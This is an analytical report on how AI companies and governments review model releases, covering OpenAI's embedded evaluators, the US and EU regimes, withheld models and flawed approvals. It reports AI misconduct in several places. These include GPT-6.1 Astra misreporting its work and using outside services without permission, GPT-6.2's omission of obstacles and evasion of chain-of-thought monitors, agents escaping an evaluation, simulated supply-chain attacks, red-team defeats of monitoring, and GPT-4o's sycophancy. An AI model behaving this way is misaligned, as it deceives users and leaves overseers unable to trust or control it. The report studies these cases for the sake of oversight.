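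At OpenAI, the restrictions on talking to staff could matter as much as the restrictions on documents. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted by thezvi, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo could look for proof in any logs it had or ask OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

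Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Both comments appear in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The lack of standards explains why the terms vary, but Anthropic had published more generous terms a month earlier.

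In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce acknowledges that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it accepts no payment. It can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public may learn least about the newest ones. However, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will get the full, unredacted findings. This may matter more for a future launch than the public report, because the committee can halt a release.

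METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to a public check.

None of these projects examines how OpenAI decides to release a model. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform those decisions.

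Embedded evaluators at OpenAI had produced few results by the start of December, since Transluce was only about to begin. Shorter tests give some idea of what they might find. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and discovered a number of new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week test at Anthropic had also found several in March.

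### Auditors and the company's own rules

An audit of a launch would begin with the company's written promises. For OpenAI, an auditor could use dated records to check whether the Safeguards Report existed before leadership made its decision, whether the SAG reviewed the version that customers received, and whether staff paused work when they couldn't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. As thezvi pointed out, none of the four assessments OpenAI announced checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closer, because METR may publish findings about the company's practices.

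Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 under Senate Bill 315. An annual audit can't be used to approve each launch when companies release several models a year, because most launches will be months old by the time an auditor looks at them. It may still discourage managers from skipping reviews before a launch, since they would know that an auditor will ask for the records.

An auditor can find that a company followed its framework without showing that the framework is adequate. Its thresholds may be too high, or it may omit a danger altogether, as OpenAI's omits political persuasion. A company can also make an audit easier to pass by writing vaguer rules. The 30-minute rule is much more useful to an auditor than "Staff will respond promptly" because it is easier to break.

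The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits companies to less than the Illinois law requires. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

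Because of the "or" in that phrase, a company could hire an evaluator to test some models and never let anyone check whether it kept its own rules. OpenAI already counts its four assessments towards the accord. In a passage quoted by ITPro, it described the commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", which reasonably describes testing monitors and safeguards but doesn't include an audit of its decisions.

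### The executive order and the release of GPT-5.6

The US government had no general power to approve AI models when it became involved in the release of GPT-5.6, and the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 did not give it that power. The order (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

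A classified process measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

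The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to those partners. People often misdescribe this as a 30-day wait before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May because he disliked that version. He told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

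Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reported that the framework expressly disclaims any power of prior approval. Section 3(c) of the order confirms this, stating that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the clause limits only what officials may do under that section, and they keep any powers they have under other laws, such as export controls.

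In *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called the order voluntary in form but noted that it sets up a government-managed review before release. The GPT-5.6 case shows that a voluntary process can still put strong pressure on a company.

In June, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. At first, only government-approved organisations and a small group of trusted partners could use it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. In early July, news outlets reported that the administration had approved a public launch, and OpenAI launched the models on 9 July. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing* gives this account, based largely on reporting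 by Axios and CNBC.

It is hard to call this a review under the executive order, because officials had until 1 August to design the framework and GPT-5.6 was on sale more than three weeks before that. OpenAI said that companies and the government were still working without final rules, so the case is weak evidence of how the finished framework works.

Little about the review is public. CAISI tested the models, but neither it nor OpenAI appears to have published which abilities it tested, what it found or what result would have been good enough. OpenAI didn't name its trusted partners. No signed decision seems to be public. OpenAI, the White House and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the reported approval. METR did publish a summary of its own pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, nearly two weeks before the launch.

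### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the same weeks, the government also imposed binding restrictions on Anthropic, rather than only making requests. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign users from the company's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with export control rules, so customers lost access to models that were already on the market. The department lifted the restrictions on Fable around the start of July, and customers could use it again a day later.

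The Hindustan Times report mentions no test that Fable failed before the suspension or passed before its return. The episode therefore shows a lot about the government's power but very little about the model. Customers had no good reason to conclude from the suspension that Fable had become more dangerous, or from its return that anyone had made it safer.

The limited preview was voluntary under the executive order, but OpenAI's managers may not have felt free to refuse the request. They knew that a competitor had just lost access to its customers, although no source shows that officials threatened OpenAI with the same treatment.

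### What "cleared" can mean

For GPT-5.6, "cleared" means that officials reportedly no longer objected to a public launch. It doesn't mean that OpenAI held a licence, since the order creates none, that the government had found the model safe, or that the model had passed a particular test. Officials might have dropped their objections because of good results or new safeguards, or because the partners had had enough time to fix their own systems.

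OpenAI made a similar claim about Astra in September. Constantin reported that Greg Brockman told journalists the US government had asked for no changes. This is useful evidence, since officials who found a serious flaw would probably ask for a change, but it is a company's account of a private review. The order's benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so even an excellent result wouldn't show whether Astra could help make a biological weapon.

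Anyone who relies on a government clearance needs to know which agency tested which version, for what dangers and with what safeguards on. Outsiders know almost none of this about the American reviews of GPT-5.6 and Astra.

OpenAI accepted the limited preview but objected to it as a normal way to launch, saying that it "believes in broad access" and that a phased rollout wasn't its preferred approach. There are good arguments for its position. A delay keeps a useful model from people who would use it well, including those who defend computer systems. A company can't prepare for a test whose standard is secret. CNBC reported that strict American controls could help Chinese developers, some of whom offer models that anyone can download and run. If customers switch to one of those models, the delay does little for safety.

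One argument for a lasting process is that only a government knows which power companies or hospitals are badly exposed to a new kind of attack, and it can warn them early. AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show that such warnings are valuable but can easily come too late. After the results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. According to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version, but the findings came out two weeks after the model went on sale.

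A government can also correct a company's misjudgement. But a review before public release wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the agents escaped from one of OpenAI's internal evaluations.

Most of OpenAI's objections are to reviews with no deadline or known standard, and the GPT-5.6 review had neither. The objections are much weaker against a short review with a deadline, a published list of the dangers it covers and a written result. Officials could publish all three and still keep the test questions secret. The argument about Chinese competitors would remain, but it applies mainly to abilities those competitors can already match.

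### What the EU can do before and after a release

The European Commission can't hold a model back for testing before its release, and no European official has to approve the launch. Even before release, though, the EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing a set amount of computing, or of learning that it will. The company must also evaluate its most capable models and reduce any serious risks they pose across the EU. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, under which it gives the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks around the time of release.

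The Commission's powers to evaluate a model begin once the model is on the market, as Constantin noted when Astra came out. Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office can then test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can demand access, including to the source code. It may evaluate the model when the company's documents are not enough to show compliance, or to investigate a serious risk.

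Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a month before OpenAI released Astra.

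## Deciding not to release

A company can hold back a model long before a regulator could order it off the market. It may cancel the release, delay it while staff run more tests or fix a fault, or open the model to fewer people than planned. These decisions can overlap. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but by November it was describing the model as one it had held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

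The public usually learns least about a cancelled model. A company that releases a model narrowly normally still publishes a system card, and if it delays a launch, the test results tend to come out when the model launches. But in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish test results only for deployments, so a model that fails its review can leave less public evidence than one that passes. Results from a model that narrowly failed would be especially useful for working out the company's threshold for release.

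### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, 25 days after launching GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

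The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story and interviewed Jain. According to a summary of the newspaper's findings by Reporter.gr, a Greek news site, OpenAI had planned to launch the model within days or weeks. It was better than the company's earlier models at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, but it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

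Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding "laziness", where it gives up as soon as a task becomes difficult. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a spreadsheet, but the file is locked. A lazy model hands the problem back, while a more persistent one might copy the data to an outside service and edit it there without the user's permission. If it then reports only that the spreadsheet is up to date, the unauthorized step becomes more dangerous because the user has no reason to check. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, so OpenAI may have trained it to persist without teaching it well enough when to stop, but the company hasn't published a cause.

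OpenAI also does not appear to have published how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had set a high standard. It never attacked the decoy system in OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face breach, and on another internal test, which measured safety when using a computer, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. GPT-6.1 Astra could have been worse than GPT-6 Astra but still much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had been willing to sell, or it could have been worse than both.

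Jain's reasons concerned the model's behaviour, not a capability threshold, although the Preparedness Framework is mainly about dangerous abilities. GPT-6 Astra had passed its review with a "Critical" rating in cybersecurity. A model that behaves badly can fail even if it is less dangerous than one that passed because reviewers trusted its behaviour and safeguards. OpenAI doesn't appear to have disclosed what the SAG recommended or who made the decision, which under its framework belongs to the chief executive or a delegate.

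### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI scrapped one trained version but kept its base model, the product of the first, most general phase of training. Later training shapes how a base model behaves. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, Jain said OpenAI would look for the root cause of the faults and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Future GPT-6 models would use the same base.

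OpenAI did release a smaller model with the same version number, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, has sections on whether Terra respects warnings and whether it avoids deceiving users. The shared version number isn't evidence that Terra ever had the larger model's faults. The recent updates on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page include Terra's card and one for an image generator, but none for GPT-6.1 Astra.

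OpenAI released the actual successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, fifty days after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

The results for GPT-6.2 Astra make the September decision harder to interpret. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", as was the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". This behavior sounds a lot like one of the two faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

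There are innocent explanations. GPT-6.2 Astra may omit obstacles much less often than GPT-6.1 Astra did. Leaving out an obstacle may also be less serious than claiming to have done something it didn't do, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem with scope entirely. But OpenAI may also have accepted a weakness in November that it had rejected in September. Publishing scores for GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests would largely settle this and would give little help to anyone planning an attack.

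GPT-6.2 Astra's good scores should also be discounted somewhat. OpenAI disclosed that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve, so he thought similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground.

### Why OpenAI may have said no

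The timing is fairly good evidence that OpenAI had a real safety concern. The announcement came a day before its annual developer conference, where it had often presented new models and services. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* pointed out that Anthropic launched a rival model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day. OpenAI also admitted that its newest model was less honest than the one already on sale. If it had only wanted to hide a mediocre product, it could have said nothing or blamed a lack of chips.

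But OpenAI also had reasons to look careful that week. It had paused training after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and it had just disclosed that its agents had accessed US government websites. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. In all of these disputes, the company could cite a public decision not to release a model as evidence that it could police itself.

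OpenAI may also have lost little by refusing to release the model. It had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a spokesperson said that more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A LessWrong post written before the cancellation, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, claimed that GPT-6.1 already existed and that OpenAI could train it largely within a week. If that's right, the company gave up a product launch but not much computing.

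None of these points shows that the safety reason was false. The faults would also have annoyed customers, who don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. Safety and commercial interest therefore at least partly favored the same decision, which made refusing to release the model easier than it would be if customers wanted to pay for the dangerous quality.

### OpenAI's open-weight model in 2025

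OpenAI had delayed a model for safety tests before, in the summer of 2025, when it was preparing to publish the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2 in 2019. On 11 July, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was postponing the launch planned for the following week to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He said OpenAI needed to take extra care because it couldn't take the weights back once they were published.

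For the main test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models, as a skilled and well-funded attacker might. They trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it web browsing and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a programming agent on hacking challenges.

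Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High" in both areas. The researchers also compared it with existing open-weight models and concluded that it might add slightly to what those could do in biology. The SAG reviewed the tests and found that the model had not reached "High". OpenAI released both models on 5 August, 25 days after Altman's post.

This delay is easier to judge than the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI published a method and results that fit the reason it had given. The company may still have had other motives. Altman had already postponed the same model in June, citing an unexpected research result rather than safety. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, on the day of the second delay, so OpenAI may also have welcomed time to improve its own.

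The test results were also favorable for OpenAI. The episode shows that the company was willing to wait more than three weeks for them, but not what it would have done if they had been bad.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a group of large technology companies and several dozen other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic published a long system card even though most of its readers couldn't use the model.

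Anthropic said in the card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction. The case is therefore evidence that Anthropic's managers were willing to be more cautious than their framework required. It is weaker evidence that frontier safety frameworks work, although people sometimes cite it as proof that they do. The managers deserve credit for their caution, but nothing in the framework would have stopped less cautious managers from selling the same model to everyone.

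Independent tests supported the claim that the model was unusually capable. AISI found that Mythos Preview could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, which no earlier model had done in AISI's tests. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

The security company AISLE was more sceptical. It reported that much smaller open models could detect some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised when given the relevant code. This is a fair challenge to the idea that only Mythos Preview could detect such flaws, but finding the relevant lines in a huge program is a large part of the work, and AISLE had done that part for the small models.

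A narrow release also suited Anthropic commercially. Exclusive access made the model famous, and serving a small group of users takes far fewer chips than serving the general public. Still, the restriction gave defenders a head start, though a short one, since Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the market by June.

### Meta's Muse

Meta's refusal is the hardest of the four to assess. In September 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). He mentioned the delay in a debate about whether the industry should slow down, and implied that the industry didn't need to.

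The delay supports his argument, since companies that hold back unsafe models on their own have less need for a joint slowdown. He therefore had a motive to mention it and to stress safety as the reason. He may well have been telling the truth, and a delay sets Meta back in a field where it has often been behind. But from his statement alone, an outsider can't tell which test worried Meta's reviewers, what they changed during the delay, or whether the model would have been ready on time without the safety problem.

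### What a refusal proves

A refusal to release a model shows that somebody inside the company can stop a launch and was willing to do so at least once. A review that could never end in "no" would be a formality. A refusal is better evidence when the company gives up a lot by not launching, and how often a company refuses also affects how much its approvals mean.

A company's refusal to release one model doesn't show that the models it does release are safe. GPT-6 Astra passed OpenAI's review in the same month that GPT-6.1 Astra failed it, yet GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden supply chain attacks in AISI's simulations. Whether OpenAI's standard was set at the right level depends on how much harm GPT-6 Astra could do, and that can't be determined from GPT-6.1 Astra's scores.

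A company can also set its safety bar too high. If GPT-6.1 Astra was only slightly less safe than its predecessor, some users may have lost a better tool for little gain in safety. Outsiders can't rule this out either.

A model that stays inside the company can still cause harm there. Many of the security incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026 involved internal models it had never planned to release, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026). Jain told the *Journal* that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships. A reviewer should therefore ask whether employees can still use a rejected model, with what tools, and who monitors it.

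Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that some of their unreleased models were harder to control and might never reach the public, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories, though Anthropic acknowledged that this wouldn't remove the risk. Neither company had announced a general halt to releases.

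Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the AI companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held" but that they also have a commercial position to protect. He was talking about their support for new laws, but the same is true of their refusals to release a model. A safety team can be sincere while executives approve the refusal partly because it will look good. Outsiders don't need to work out the mix of motives if the company publishes the failed tests and the score it required.

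Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for deciding not to release GPT-6.1 Astra but objected that a private company shouldn't be the one to make that decision. The objection holds even if OpenAI chose well. Its executives could have released the model on the same evidence, and the public, which had never seen that evidence, would have been unlikely to notice the mistake before the model caused trouble.

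## How a passed review can mislead

A company can also make the opposite mistake and approve a model that it should have held back. OpenAI has admitted doing this with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew after a few days. In the other cases below, the evidence of a mistake is weaker. Testers had little time or worked on a different version, or approval may never have been given, but nobody has shown that serious harm followed. These cases still matter because a company that skips a step without consequences has less reason to take that step next time.

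### Tests that leave out the fault

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually candid account of how the update passed the company's review.

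During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably favoured flattery. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

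Reviewers then had four kinds of evidence. Automated tests covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Expert testers talked to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on harm by malicious users and on sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

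The automated tests generally looked good and the users liked the model, but none of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

The A/B test was also less independent than it seemed. User approval had helped make the model flattering, and OpenAI then used user approval as evidence that the model was ready. A flattering model should do well on a test of whether people like it, so running the test on ten times as many users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

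Some of the expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. These impressions were OpenAI's only reason to hold back the update, since its measurements all supported release. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the people who had used the model.

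He is right about this launch, but that's easier to see afterwards. Testers may feel that something is slightly off about many updates, and OpenAI hasn't said how often they do. A company that cancelled a release every time would release very little. A more practical rule would be to investigate before launch whenever the testers and the measurements disagree. In this case, staff could have shown the old and new versions a set of bad business plans and compared how much each praised them, which might have taken an afternoon.

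By Sunday, 27 April, soon after the model's release, OpenAI staff could see that it wasn't behaving as they had intended. They changed its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) that night, and on Monday began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a four-day fault can reach many people. The company had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it proactively.

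OpenAI promised to change its process in several ways:

- It would treat behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good.
- It would give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing in the final decision.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and improve its automated tests and A/B experiments in general.
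- It would test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec, its published description of how they should behave.
- For some releases, it would let volunteers try the model in an "alpha" phase and comment before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise to block launches over behaviour is the most important of these, because a test that can't stop a launch is easy to ignore. Before making it, OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. Seventeen months later it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over this sort of problem, which suggests the promise had some effect.

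The new sycophancy tests are useful but narrower, since they cover a fault OpenAI already knows about. A reviewer can do more by asking, before seeing any scores, what this update might have made worse. If the company has just started rewarding a model for pleasing people, the obvious thing to test is whether it has become sycophantic.

### Too little time to look

OpenAI released the original GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That July, the *Washington Post* reported that the company had compressed its tests for severe risks into a single week, and that employees had received invitations to a launch party before the tests began.

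An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Another representative told the newspaper that top executives fully supported the preparedness team, which ran the tests. He said he had seen in April that time would be short and had agreed with the executives that, if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. He also said the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that the group would have little time to study the results.

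The party is weak evidence of recklessness, because any large launch needs planning and a company can cancel a party. The fallback is better evidence in OpenAI's favour. It made rejecting the new version much easier, since reviewers could do so without cancelling the whole event. The short notice to the SAG is more worrying. Its members were there to question the results, and they can't do that properly if the results arrive just before the launch.

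Testing seems to have remained short the following year. On 11 April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, down from months previously. Outside testers had about six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

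OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, thought the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is a reasonable answer for tests that already exist. A computer can run overnight tests that once took a team weeks, so the number of days isn't a good measure of how much testing took place.

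Automating tests helps less with problems that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose testers take 60 days on average to find a fault, with the same chance of finding it each day. The chance that they find it within *t* days is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/60), or about 11% in one week and 95% in six months. Real discoveries are less regular, and more testers would speed them up. But automating last year's tests doesn't shorten the 60 days much, because somebody still has to think of something new to test.

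A reviewer can check for this problem by finding out when the company set the launch date, when testers received the model, when the approver received the results, and when the model launched. If the company set the launch date first and the results arrived the evening before launch, the approver was under heavy pressure to say yes. The reviewer can also ask the testers what they would have examined with another two weeks. If they list many serious dangers, the review wasn't finished.

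The simplest remedy is a minimum testing period that starts when testers receive the version the company intends to release. The company should announce a launch date only after the approver has seen the results. If it can't avoid a fixed date, it can at least prepare an older, tested version to launch in place of the new one, as OpenAI did in 2024. A minimum period delays good models as well as bad ones, so it makes more sense for a new frontier model than for a small update.

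### Testing one version and releasing another

Companies can save time by starting the tests while they are still training the model, but reviewers may then approve a checkpoint that customers never use. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI often ran its safety tests on earlier checkpoints, and that a former member of its technical staff called it bad practice to release a model different from the one evaluated. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it released.

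OpenAI may well have been right that most of the versions it tested were basically identical to the ones it launched. Training often changes very little in its last days, and the former employee did not point to a dangerous ability that the company had missed by testing an earlier version. But a company can know that two versions are basically identical only if it has compared them, and OpenAI's reply to the newspaper did not include a comparison. Outsiders have no good way to tell which account is right.

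In the flattery case later that month, OpenAI evaluated the final combined version of the update, so the tested and released versions matched. But staff had also tested the changes separately, and those results didn't predict how the changes would behave together. An adjustment made after safety tests could likewise have effects the tests didn't predict, which is why it matters to compare the tested version with the released one.

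Tests on an early checkpoint are fairly good evidence of the released model's knowledge but much weaker evidence of its behavior. If a checkpoint has a lot of knowledge about viruses, the final model almost certainly does too, because that knowledge comes mostly from the long first phase of training. Refusals and honesty depend more on later training, which is the part a company is most likely to adjust in the last few weeks before release.

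The *Financial Times* described another such gap. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models and testing how dangerous they could become, but the newspaper reported that it had done so only to a limited extent, using an older and less capable model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the commitment but said the public deserved to know if the company wasn't keeping it. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed recipe for this kind of test and that it was confident in its methods. Its new Preparedness Framework, published four days after the article, calls for such fine-tuning when the company plans to release a model's weights.

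The clearest warning sign is a report that doesn't identify the tested version, or that calls it something like "near-final". The company can easily fix this with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one number in the model's weights changes the hash, so staff can record the tested model's hash in the Capabilities Report and compare it with the released model's hash.

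Even if the reviewed and released weights have the same hash, the released model can still behave differently, because its behaviour also depends on the system prompt, the filters and the tools it can use. OpenAI once reduced the flattery in GPT-4o by changing only the system prompt. The review record should therefore include all three. If any of them differs at release, staff can rerun a fixed set of tests on the released version. They should decide beforehand how large a difference in the results would reopen the full review, because almost any difference can look small after a long week of testing.

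### Approvals that nobody gave

In the cases so far, somebody had reviewed and approved the model, but former OpenAI directors and employees have also accused Sam Altman of claiming or allowing approvals that didn't exist. Most of these accusations concern the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft ran together. Microsoft described it as a review of new models before their first release or later deployment, under processes the two companies had established in 2021. They used it for several models, including GPT-4.

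In the first dispute, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which neither company had yet released. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft hadn't obtained the safety board's approval. He said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that it did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

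Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied this at the time, saying the tests in India hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" reviewed and approved it. Microsoft had also told Semafor in February 2023 that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. That doesn't settle whether the tests used GPT-4, because Microsoft could have switched models over the next two years.

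In 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* published an excerpt from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey, and the excerpt supported Kokotajlo's account. According to the summary *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, insiders told Hagey that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval and that Altman had not told OpenAI's directors.

Kokotajlo and Hagey may have heard this from some of the same people, so their accounts don't count as independent confirmations. Microsoft's statements are also hard to reconcile. It dates the board's processes to 2021, yet Shaw credited the early 2023 approval to the board's predecessor. Perhaps the processes existed before the board had its name, but Microsoft wouldn't have needed to explain this if it had a dated approval to show.

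The second dispute concerns what Altman told OpenAI's board of directors. According to the same summary of Hagey's reporting, he said in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

The third is about GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. In the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a for-profit company, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath by video that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). According to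 thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, Hagey had identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo a year earlier and reported that OpenAI's head lawyer denied having said it was cleared to skip the board.

Tasha McCauley, another former director, also testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, according to a press report reposted by SarkariForms. Her testimony may add little to Murati's, because much of the directors' evidence against Altman had come from Murati.

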